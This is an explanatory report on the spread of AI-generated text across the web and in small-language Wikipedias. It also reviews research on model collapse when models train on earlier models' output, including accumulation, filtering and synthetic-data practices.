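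AI text can spread faster across the web even while its share of new articles is flat. Most crawled pages are not new, and each year new pages replace some old human ones. If half of the new pages contain AI text, the overall share will climb towards half for years. A rise of 8.1 points a year would require roughly a quarter of crawled pages to be replaced annually. That is possible, but a plateau alone doesn't explain why growth sped up after January 2025. AI text is probably still spreading on pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product descriptions and small business websites, where Visokay and colleagues found most of the increase.

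The reason the share of AI-generated articles stopped rising is less clear. Graphite, a marketing firm, makes the informed guess that publishers found AI articles did badly in search results. Writers may also be editing chatbot drafts more heavily, which would make the AI text harder to detect.

### Less variety and no measured rise in errors

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text has made the web less varied and less accurate. To measure variety, they used a program to convert each page's text into numbers that represent its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of pages were. The average similarity was 33% higher among pages with AI text (0.070) than among the others (0.053). Pages were also more similar overall in months with more AI text.

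The scores are still very low on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, so AI pages are far from interchangeable. The difference could also reflect what people use AI for. If businesses use it mainly for marketing, the pages would resemble one another even if people wrote them. The results for tone fit this explanation. AI pages scored 0.70 for positive tone and other pages 0.34, and advertising is positive whether or not AI writes it. Comparing AI and human pages on the same subjects would separate the effect of AI from the effect of subject. The team also compared writing styles and found no significant loss of variety.

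A model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators checked them against reliable sources. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of AI text, though three quarters of the Americans the team surveyed believed it had.

The test was probably too small to settle the matter. Each annotator checked five pages, and a fifth of the work overlapped, so the team covered about 200 pages across 33 months, or six a month. If AI pages contained twice as many false claims as human pages, the overall error rate would have risen by only about a third by 2025, which is too small a change to detect with six pages a month. The scoring could also miss obscure falsehoods. When annotators found no reliable source for or against a claim, they marked it "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. Claims about bixonimania would probably have been marked this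 way in 2024.

### Wikipedia in languages with little text online

The figures are least reliable for languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English on them contained AI text, but reasonable changes to the model moved the estimate between 13.3% and 18.4%. The detector, Open Pangram, caught only 36% of the AI-generated texts in other languages. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that no test collection covered, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

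The evidence on the smallest languages comes mainly from Wikipedia, and much of it concerns machine translation. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained such text. The African figures are the volunteers' impressions, not counts. But *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), a study of data quality across editions, cites earlier research that found machine-translated text in some small editions, some of it incomprehensible to native speakers.

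Translation tools work worst in languages with little text to learn from. Someone who doesn't speak Inuktitut can use one to add an article to the Inuktitut Wikipedia without seeing that the grammar is wrong, and the edition may have too few fluent editors to fix it. The developers of the next translation tool then collect the article as an example of Inuktitut. Their model learns the language only from text, and they have few other examples to outweigh the bad one. A thousand bad articles would be a tiny share of the millions in English but half of an edition with 2,000.

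The damage is harder to notice because Wikipedia is also used for testing. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* points out that researchers use it both to train multilingual models and to build the benchmarks that measure them. A model that has learned broken Inuktitut could score well on a test made from the same broken pages. This risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much bad Wikipedia articles have harmed any particular translation tool. Measuring it would be hard for commercial tools, whose training data is mostly secret.

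Better translation software doesn't remove the problem, because a fluent translation can still be false. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted a number of people who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some of the translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others added paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

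Translation can also carry AI text from one Wikipedia edition to another. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found a leading contributor to the Italian edition with 57 articles that one detector flagged and another did not. The contributor had translated them from French but disclosed this only in a personal drafting area. If the articles were machine-translated and the French text was itself AI-generated, Italian readers would have no notice of either.

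### Keeping text from before 2022

Some people have responded by keeping older text separate. In 2023 John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website that lists collections from before the spread of generative AI, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and an archive of computer code that GitHub stored in the Arctic in 2020. He named it Low-background Steel, after steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors sought out this older steel because later steel contained traces of fallout.

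Common Crawl's older snapshots serve the same purpose, since nobody can backdate a capture. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their sampled pages with detector scores, including about 1.8 million pages with English text from before 2022. Other researchers could use these to measure how often new detectors raise false alarms or to check which words and subjects have become rare.

Old snapshots contain some machine text, especially in small languages. Brooks and colleagues note that the Cebuano and Swedish editions of Wikipedia contain millions of pages made by automatic methods. A single program wrote many of them from databases in the 2010s. Swedish has plenty of other text online, but a 2021 corpus of Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, may consist largely of a program's stock sentences about places and species. Web text stopped being clean earlier in Cebuano than in English, and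 some languages may have no clean collection at all.

Other projects ended, including wordfreq, a free data set of how often people use each word in many languages. Its developer, Robyn Speer, compiled it from books, subtitles, news, social media and the web. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, a note from September 2024, Speer explained that the data would stop at 2021 because AI text had made the web unreliable as evidence of how people write, and also because social media companies had begun to charge for data they used to give away. People had also become defensive about anyone who collected their writing in bulk, usually to train AI, and Speer did not want to work on anything that could be confused with that kind of collection.

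The Pew study suggests what an updated wordfreq would have measured. Bestvater and colleagues compared early 2023 with 2026 among pages published after ChatGPT's release. A group of words that models use unusually often, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", had more than doubled in frequency. Em dashes had nearly doubled, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had almost tripled, though they were still rare. Some of this may come from people imitating chatbots, which a linguist would want to record as a real change in the language, but a word count can't separate their writing from text that chatbots wrote.

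Because wordfreq ended in 2021, its figures are still usable as a baseline, but there is no comparable record of the words people have adopted since. Psychologists who choose common and rare words for reading experiments would have to use an ageing list.

A training corpus that stopped at 2022 would lose much more. Models trained on it would know nothing of later events or research, or of later corrections to older work. Text from before 2022 is mostly free of AI writing, but it still contains mistakes. A corpus from 2021, for example, would include many papers that journals have since retracted, without the retraction notices. It would also include the garbled page behind "vegetative electron microscopy" but not the 2025 articles that explain it.

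A cutoff at 2022 would also discard a great deal of human writing. If 24% of the qualifying pages in August 2026 contained AI text, the cutoff would exclude the 76% that had none. Developers could keep more human writing by treating pages differently by source, since government and university sites still have fairly little AI text. However, those sites are mostly in rich countries and in widely spoken languages. An Inuktitut speaker who started writing online in 2024 is adding to a very small body of text, and the cutoff would exclude that person's work along with the bad translations.

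## Training each model on the last model's output

A developer who keeps collecting web text written after 2022 trains partly on the output of earlier models. In 2023, several groups of researchers began testing how this affects later models. They started with the most extreme case, in which each new model learns only from the previous model's output. They call each round of training a generation.

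Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on text. An early version of their paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, circulated in 2023, and Nature published it in July 2024. They distinguish early collapse, when models lose the rare cases in their data, from late collapse, when the output has much less variety and little in common with the original data.

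### From church towers to jackrabbits

The team fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write a 64-token continuation of each block, which gave an artificial data set as large as the real one. They trained a new model on this data set, had it write the next one in the same way, and continued to the ninth generation. They repeated the sequence five times.

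They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. At each point in a real article, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and perplexity averages these probabilities:

perplexity = 1 / geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual next tokens

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

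OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles (lower is better). Models fine-tuned on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse, between 54 and 62. That is a large decline, but their perplexity was still about half that of the untuned model, so they had learned a good deal from the generated text. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the real text.

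The team also used the first model to rate how predictable the later models' passages were. More and more of them were very predictable, but a growing minority were ones the first model would hardly ever have produced. The models were becoming more monotonous and making new mistakes.

The team printed one example, in which the models continue a passage about who designed English parish churches:

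| Generation | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | An 18th-century church in Guernsey "dates from the late 19th century" |
| 1 | There is a St Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires |
| 5 | A list of 24 languages into which something had been translated |
| 9 | A place is home to large populations of black-, white-, blue-, red- and yellow-tailed jackrabbits |

The generation 0 model was trained only on human writing, yet it contradicted itself about the date of a church. A small model can therefore write falsehoods without being trained on another model's output. The passages from later generations drift off the subject and keep listing items.

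Some of this may come from the team's use of beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so it favours predictable text even before any retraining. Beam search also tends to repeat itself, so the team ran the experiment again with a penalty for repetition. Perplexity doubled, because the models avoided repeats by choosing worse words. Repetition is therefore not the only cause, but the penalty did not remove beam search's preference for probable text.

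### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, which can add up from one generation to the next.

The main source of error is finite sampling. A model generates a limited amount of text, and anything missing from that text is also missing from the next model's training data. This error would disappear if the samples were infinitely large.

Another error comes from limited capacity, when a model is too simple to represent its data. If the data have two humps, like the heights of a mixed group of jockeys and basketball players, a model that can only draw a single hump will put most people in the middle, where there are actually few. If there were no other errors, this would happen only once, because the next model can copy a single hump perfectly.

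The last comes from imperfect learning. Even with unlimited data and a large enough model, the training procedure may be biased toward some solutions, and the next generation inherits that bias and adds to it.

### A bell curve that narrows

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see with a bell curve. Suppose that each generation draws M random values from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them. The spread of a curve is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the fit uses the sample's own mean and divides by M, the variance comes out slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

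average variance after n generations = original variance × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With M = 100, each generation loses 1% of the spread on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. A few runs in which the spread happened to grow pull that average up, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by M − 1. The average variance then stays constant, but almost every run still narrows, and after 100 generations the median run has about 36% of its original variance. The changes multiply, so equal percentage losses and gains leave a curve narrower. A curve that loses 10% of its variance and then gains 10% ends with 99% of what it started with. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with the corrected fit and a fixed sample size, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Uncorrected bias speeds this up, and *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness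 in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing such bias also slows the loss of variety in neural networks.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. But Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proved that a bell curve's variance does not shrink to zero if the sample size grows faster than linearly over the generations. With sample sizes of 100, 400, 900 and so on, a typical run keeps about 98% of its variance indefinitely. With sample sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on, the variance eventually falls to zero, but so slowly that about 95% is left after 100 generations.

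Large samples help for the same reason. With a million draws per generation, 100 generations remove about 0.01% of the variance. Training corpora contain billions of documents, so finite sampling alone would hardly narrow the middle of the distribution, but it matters at the edges, where even a huge corpus has only a few examples.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that an event makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original data and each model writes a sample of 1,000 items. The chance that the event is missing from the first sample is

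(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A model that copies the frequencies in its sample exactly would then give the event a probability of zero. No later sample could contain it, so no later model could restore it. If the event survives the first round, it is at risk again in the next, and the losses build up:

| Share of the original data | Examples expected in 1,000 items | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 generations |
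|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

The event's average frequency across many runs stays at 1 in 1,000. In the 16% of runs where it survives ten generations, it is therefore about six times too common on average. The same process, which biologists call genetic drift, makes small populations lose rare gene variants by chance. Shumailov and colleagues show that eventually only one event remains, and that each event's chance of being that one equals its original share of the data.

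A larger sample protects more facts, but the rarest are still at risk. In a corpus of a billion documents, those are the facts that only a few documents mention. Shumailov and colleagues point out that such facts often concern marginalised groups.

Real language models don't simply copy frequencies. They can produce sentences that were not in their training data, and a fine-tuned model retains much of what it learned before. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether rare forms vanish from real models.

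Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this with two larger seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral. They ran ten generations of 50,000 passages, starting each from the same base model so that only text passed from one generation to the next. They took the idea from laboratory studies in which each participant learns an invented language from the previous participant's answers. Over a chain of learners, unpredictable forms tend to drop out and the language becomes more regular.

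The models did much the same to English. Guo and colleagues grouped 50 kinds of sentence pattern by frequency and measured the variety in each group by its entropy, which is highest when all the patterns are equally common. In Llama-2, the rarest quarter of the patterns kept 32% of its entropy after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rare irregular verb forms disappeared early, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, but the models still used "went" in 94% of suitable places in the tenth. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, and basic sentence structures lasted nearly nine.

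Guo and colleagues also report that how the rate of loss varies with frequency closely matches published data on people. They did not test people and models side by side, so the match is only suggestive. The order in which the forms disappeared is stronger evidence because it agrees with the arithmetic above.

### Faces, digits and three kinds of loop

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) did the corresponding work on images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first posted on 4 July 2023. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a reference to mad cow disease, which is thought to spread when cattle eat the remains of infected cattle.

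They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, the kind behind many current image generators, on 60,000 handwritten digits. They trained every generation from scratch, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had fine-tuned an existing model. Quality was the share of generated images that closely resembled real ones, and diversity was the share of real images that had a close match among the generated ones. They compared three loops that differ in how much real data each generation sees:

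| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only generated images | Quality and diversity both fall |
| Synthetic augmentation | The same real images every time, plus generated ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real images every time, plus generated ones | No steady decline if there is enough new real data |

In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the damage was obvious by about the fifth. The digits were illegible by the tenth. The result for the loop with fresh data is less well supported than the other two, because the team tested that loop on digits and simulated bell curves but not on faces.

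The outcome also depended on a setting, common in image generators, that favours typical, good-looking pictures over unusual ones. With that setting on, the faces kept their quality but lost variety faster, and the digit model ended up drawing roughly one version of each digit. People who post generated images online probably select in the same way, and beam search does so for text by keeping the most probable output.

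### Repetition caused by a software setting

The models in the Nature experiment were repeating phrases within ten generations, and in another experiment, from 2023, the output shrank to a handful of distinct strings. Theory predicts a slower loss of variety, but Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that the way researchers generate random numbers can cause a loss this fast.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers determined by a value called a seed. If a researcher sets a single seed for a batch of prompts in vLLM, a common program for running language models, every prompt gets the same random draws. A phrase that those draws happen to favour then turns up in many unrelated texts. Training the next model on those texts makes it more likely to produce the phrase, and if the researcher reuses the seed, the same draws favour the phrase again.

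Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on its own output for three generations with one unchanged random seed. The share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 98% to 15%, and one phrase ended up in every sample. With a new seed in each generation, the share was still 95%. Changing the seed afterward only partly reversed the damage. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed, the model trained with the repeated seed still opened 46% of its texts with the same phrase.

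Using a separate seed for every prompt fixed the fault but did not eliminate collapse. Of eight models trained this way, five drifted slowly, as theory predicts, and three became incoherent within three generations. One of the three produced strings of brackets and punctuation. Counting unique phrases did not detect the incoherence, because nonsense rarely repeats itself, so a broken model can appear healthy in a study that measures only repetition.

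It is unclear how many earlier results the fault affected. Liu and Han found signs of it in the released data of one peer-reviewed study, where three quarters of the texts from one round appeared 54 to 60 times each, but they did not check other studies. The fault probably doesn't explain the Nature experiment, which used beam search, a method that normally involves no random draws.

### What the experiments assume

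In both the main run of the Nature experiment and the fully synthetic image loop, each generation discards all earlier data, and nobody filters the new data before training. The opening diagram of the Nature article instead shows generated data being added to existing data, which is closer to how the web works. Common Crawl keeps its old captures, and most of the pages it adds still show no sign of AI text. Keeping old data changes the results a great deal.

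The experiments are also small and fast. Nine generations of web-trained models would take about nine years at one a year, and the models would learn from one another's output as well as their own. Apart from the model in the study with the repeated texts, the largest language model in the experiments described here has seven billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current models. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat their work with larger models, but they chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

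Developers filter the data they train on. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested whether filtering helps. They put four code-writing models through five rounds in which each model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. In some runs they did not filter the programs. In others they applied fixed checks, such as whether Python could compile the program, or had the model score its own work and kept the highest-scoring quarter. The table gives the share of attempts that passed HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests.

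| Model | Before | No filter | Best fixed check | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs checks that are independent of the model. Their theoretical argument is sound. A model that gives the same score to everything it writes filters nothing, and in one of their runs the self-review scores rose while the programs got worse. But their results don't show that independent checks worked better than self-review. On HumanEval+, three of the four models did better with self-review. On a second test, each approach did better for two models, and two models did best with no filter.

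The fixed checks were probably too weak. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. None of the filters tested whether the answers were right. The fixed checks tested form, as do the filters that developers apply to web pages.

Guo and colleagues had more success with a filter that tested whether a passage was useful to a reader. They used a larger model to check, among other things, whether it could answer questions from each passage and whether the passage contradicted itself, and they kept the top 70%. Their score for how systematically sentence structure follows meaning was 0.41 at the start and 0.48 after ten generations. It fell to 0.31 without a filter and to 0.33 when they discarded 30% of the passages at random, so the benefit came from which passages they kept.

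The filter was less effective at preserving rare forms. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without the filter. A filter can only choose among the passages a model still writes, so it can slow the loss of a rare form but cannot restore one the model has stopped producing.

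## Training on real and generated data together

In the loops that collapsed fastest, only the first model trained on the original data. On the web, however, most old pages stay online when new ones appear, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the loop. In one, each model's output replaced the earlier training data. In the other, the data accumulated, so each new model trained on the original data plus everything earlier models had written.

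### Stories, molecules and faces

The team used small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) and TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the team then trained the next model from scratch. The table shows the published scores converted to perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
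|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

Every model got worse when generated text replaced the original stories, but improved slightly when generated text was added to them. Replacement still did harm when the team let the generated collection grow to the size of the accumulated one. GPT-2 then scored 8.8 in the fourth generation, so the extra text did not make up for losing the original stories.

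The generated stories probably contributed little to the improvement under accumulation. Later models trained on more text and therefore for longer, which helps a small model whatever the text is. In a run with a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original data gave a perplexity of 12.9. Adding three generated collections lowered it to 9.8, but three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 7.3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the "real" stories, which came from TinyStories. The experiment therefore shows that a loop stays close to its starting text if it keeps that text, but provides little evidence of how well it preserves the variety of human writing.

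The same comparison on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules gave a similar result over eight generations. The error stayed roughly constant with accumulation, but with replacement it jumped in the first generation trained on generated shapes and then hardly changed.

The results were worse for photographs of faces. With replacement, the image generator ended up producing a single face. With accumulation, its error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces lost detail. They still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The model could still reproduce glasses when the team gave it a photograph of someone wearing them, but it had stopped generating them unprompted.

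### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, is simple enough that the effect of training on generated data can be calculated exactly. Suppose noise in the real data makes the first model miss the truth by a random error e₁. That model then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model fits those labels.

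If the new labels replace the old ones, the second model inherits e₁ and adds an error of its own, e₂. This continues in every generation:

model n = truth + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their squares add up. If the first model's expected squared error is V, the nth model's is n × V. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already proved this.

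If the labels accumulate, the nth model fits n sets at once. Every set has the same inputs, so the result is the average of n separate fits. The first n − 1 sets average out to the previous model. The previous model also labelled the newest set, which on its own would give that model plus eₙ. Therefore

model n = [(n − 1) × model n−1 + (model n−1 + eₙ)] / n = model n−1 + eₙ/n

Each new error now counts for only 1/n, and its square for 1/n²:

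expected squared error = V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. The table gives the error as a multiple of V. The third column is for replacement with a generated set that grows to match the accumulated one in size. The last column shows the error if people had labelled every set.

| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with a growing set | Accumulating | All real labels |
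|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by about 1.55. Training on ten real datasets instead would have cut the error to a tenth.

### When the training budget stays fixed

Accumulation assumes that each model trains on more data than the last, which a developer may not be able to afford. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the real and generated data in a pool but trained each new model on a fixed-size sample from it. By the tenth generation, only about a tenth of each sample is real.

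The team tested this in five settings, including bell curves, regression and language models trained on TinyStories. The error was between those for replacement and full accumulation. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than with full accumulation. When the team published, nobody had proved that the error must level off, so the evidence for a plateau comes from simulations and small models.

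The proof for full accumulation, where each generation's data is added to all the earlier data, covers values drawn from a bell curve. With 100 values in each generation, the average variance settles at 98.4% of the original. When each generation's data instead replaced the previous generation's, the typical run had lost nearly two thirds of its variance by the hundredth generation.

### When more data stop helping

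A bounded error is small comfort to a developer who has just collected ten times as much text. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a larger corpus still helps if a constant share of it is synthetic. They also used linear regression. The real examples follow the true relationship, while the synthetic ones follow a slightly different one. When the corpus is large compared with the model,

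error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of parameters, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² the average squared gap between the two relationships. The model ends up fitting a blend of the two, which is off by p times the gap, and squaring that gives the second term. The first term shrinks as the corpus grows, but the second does not contain n, so no amount of extra data reduces it.

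With the noise and the gap both set to 1, the formula gives:

| Synthetic share | Error that always remains | Examples per parameter before it equals the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.0625 | 16 |

The best-known claim from this work is that as little as 1 synthetic example in 1,000 can stop a larger corpus from helping. The figure in the preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) was 1%. Any share above zero leaves some error that more data cannot remove, so neither figure is a threshold. At 1 in 1,000, that error is a millionth, and a developer would need a million examples per parameter before it mattered as much as the error from having limited data. Ott's summary, that the result proves 0.1% of synthetic data can halt progress, is correct for an unlimited corpus, but readers could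 easily mistake it for a warning about any corpus with a trace of AI text.

The proof also assumes that, as the corpus grows, the synthetic share stays constant and the synthetic examples stay wrong in the same way. If either the share or the gap between synthetic and real data shrinks towards zero, so does the remaining error. "Synthetic" here means any data that differ systematically from the test data. Developers have always trained on some biased human writing, which would leave the same kind of error.

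Dohmatob and colleagues also trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on simple stories, replacing between 0.1% and 100% of them with versions generated by another model. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional training text. The team expects improvement to stop eventually but did not observe a plateau, so only their theory supports a complete halt.

One possible remedy is to have each new model relabel the synthetic examples before the next round. In tests, this restored the normal rate of improvement but did worse than discarding the synthetic half and training on the real half alone. It also requires the developer to know which examples are synthetic and to keep finding real data at least as fast as synthetic data accumulate.

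### A dispute about what to measure

These results are compatible because they answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit from one generation to the next, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether additional data are as useful as real data would be. In the regression table, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the error is 1.55, compared with 0.10 for real labels.

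Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the same confusion throughout the field. They read 28 papers on model collapse and counted eight definitions, some of which give opposite verdicts on one experiment. Applied to accumulation, four of them come out like this:

| What counts as collapse | Did it happen when data accumulated? |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | No, in regression it never exceeds 1.645 times the first model's |
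| Error rises at all | Yes for regression and faces, no for the stories |
| More data help less than real data would | Yes |
| Rare cases disappear | Probably for the faces, which lost their glasses |

Alemohammad and colleagues tested a training loop that kept its real photographs of faces and added generated ones. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the plateau in the same graph as evidence that keeping it prevents collapse. Both descriptions fit the graph, and a developer would want to know both that the error doubled and that it stopped rising.

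Schaeffer is not neutral, since he and the position paper's senior author, Sanmi Koyejo, also co-wrote both accumulation studies. They and their colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers keep old data, add more and filter better. But they still expect models to lose some rare material, and say nobody knows how much or how fast.

They also calculated how long total collapse would take in the simplest loop, where each generation only copies the frequencies in its sample. With as much text as the public web holds, people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse begin, although rare facts can vanish much earlier.

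### New human text alongside generated text

Most of these studies start with one batch of real data and add only generated data afterwards. On the web, people keep writing, so real and generated text keep arriving together. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) noted that theorists had paid comparatively little attention to this case.

In November 2026 Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked it out for a bell curve. In every round a batch of real and generated values joins the pool, and the model fits the whole pool without knowing which values are which. They proved that the fitted curve approaches the true one exactly when this sum grows without limit:

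(real share of batch 1 × batch 1's share of the pool) + (the same for batch 2) + …

If all batches are the same size, the nth batch makes up about 1/n of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any constant share of real data, even 1%, is enough for the curve to converge to the truth. If the real share itself fell in proportion to 1/n, the terms would shrink like 1/n², the sum would approach a limit, and the curve would settle some distance from the truth. Even then, the expected squared error of the curve's centre would be at most twice that of the first model.

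The estimate of the centre improves at the normal rate while less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly once the generated share passes half. The paper's equations imply that with 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much for real data alone. Estimates of the share of AI text in new English pages and articles range from 35% to 50%, close to the point where the slowdown starts.

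Mixing in generated data increases the error even below that point. If a quarter of each batch is generated, the squared error is about twice what it would be with the same amount of real data. A perfect filter that removed the generated quarter would reduce it to about 1.33 times. That is a reason to keep working on detection, although these figures are for a bell curve, which is much simpler than a language model. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small photographs with different shares of real data, and the results broadly agreed with the theory.

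The main disagreement with Dohmatob and colleagues is over whether generated data improve. In the bell-curve loop, each model learns from the whole pool, so its output gets closer to the truth as the model does. In their regression analysis, the gap between generated and real data stays fixed. The web contains both kinds of generated data, since a page that a chatbot wrote in 2023 keeps its mistakes for as long as it stays online, while newer models may add better pages. Neither proof settles which effect is stronger in real corpora.

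Other theoretical work has found exceptions to the reassuring results. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulation prevents collapse for a broad class of statistical models under standard conditions, but it also constructed artificial cases outside those conditions that collapse arbitrarily quickly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proved that in networks of models that train on each other's output, which models collapse depends on how data flows between them. Such networks are closer to the real web, where a developer's crawl collects text from its own chatbots and its rivals'.

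Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, used infectious disease equations to treat corpora and models as two populations that infect each other. With rough estimates of how common AI text is, contamination kept spreading in all three scenarios, and detecting synthetic text had the most influence on the outcome. The scenarios are illustrations that depend on the assumptions behind the equations. They also cover only how far AI text spreads, and a corpus can contain a lot of it without making a model noticeably worse.

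### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also generate training data deliberately, because human text is scarce where they need more of it. According to Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, generated examples supplement human data and fill gaps, particularly for rare cases. When models train on earlier models' output without such control, rare cases instead become rarer. The difference is how developers prepare the text before training.

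Developers check generated data before training on it. An AI system can write thousands of solutions to a programming problem, and a developer can run each against tests and delete the failures. The check adds information that the model didn't have, so the next model does not inherit every mistake. The quality of the check matters, since the code-writing models in the previous section still got worse when the filter only tested whether a program compiled. Developers can test answers directly in maths and code, but to check an essay about a medieval king they would need human readers or another model, and a second model may share the first one's errors.

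Models can also rewrite existing web pages as cleaner prose or as questions and answers. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes the chip company NVIDIA's framework for producing synthetic data, cites a recipe for this kind of rewriting. The facts and the range of subjects still come from the original pages, so rewriting probably loses less variety than having a model write from scratch. But the style becomes more uniform, and the model may introduce errors.

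Finally, developers choose what to generate and how much. The same framework draws on collections of invented people whose characteristics follow real population statistics. Names and occupations come from these collections instead of the model, which might otherwise keep generating the same name, such as Elena Vasquez.

When chatbot text enters a corpus through a web crawl, nobody has checked it, whoever published it chose the subject, and the developer doesn't know how much of it there is. A company can remove a synthetic collection from its next training run, but it can't remove generated text it never identified.

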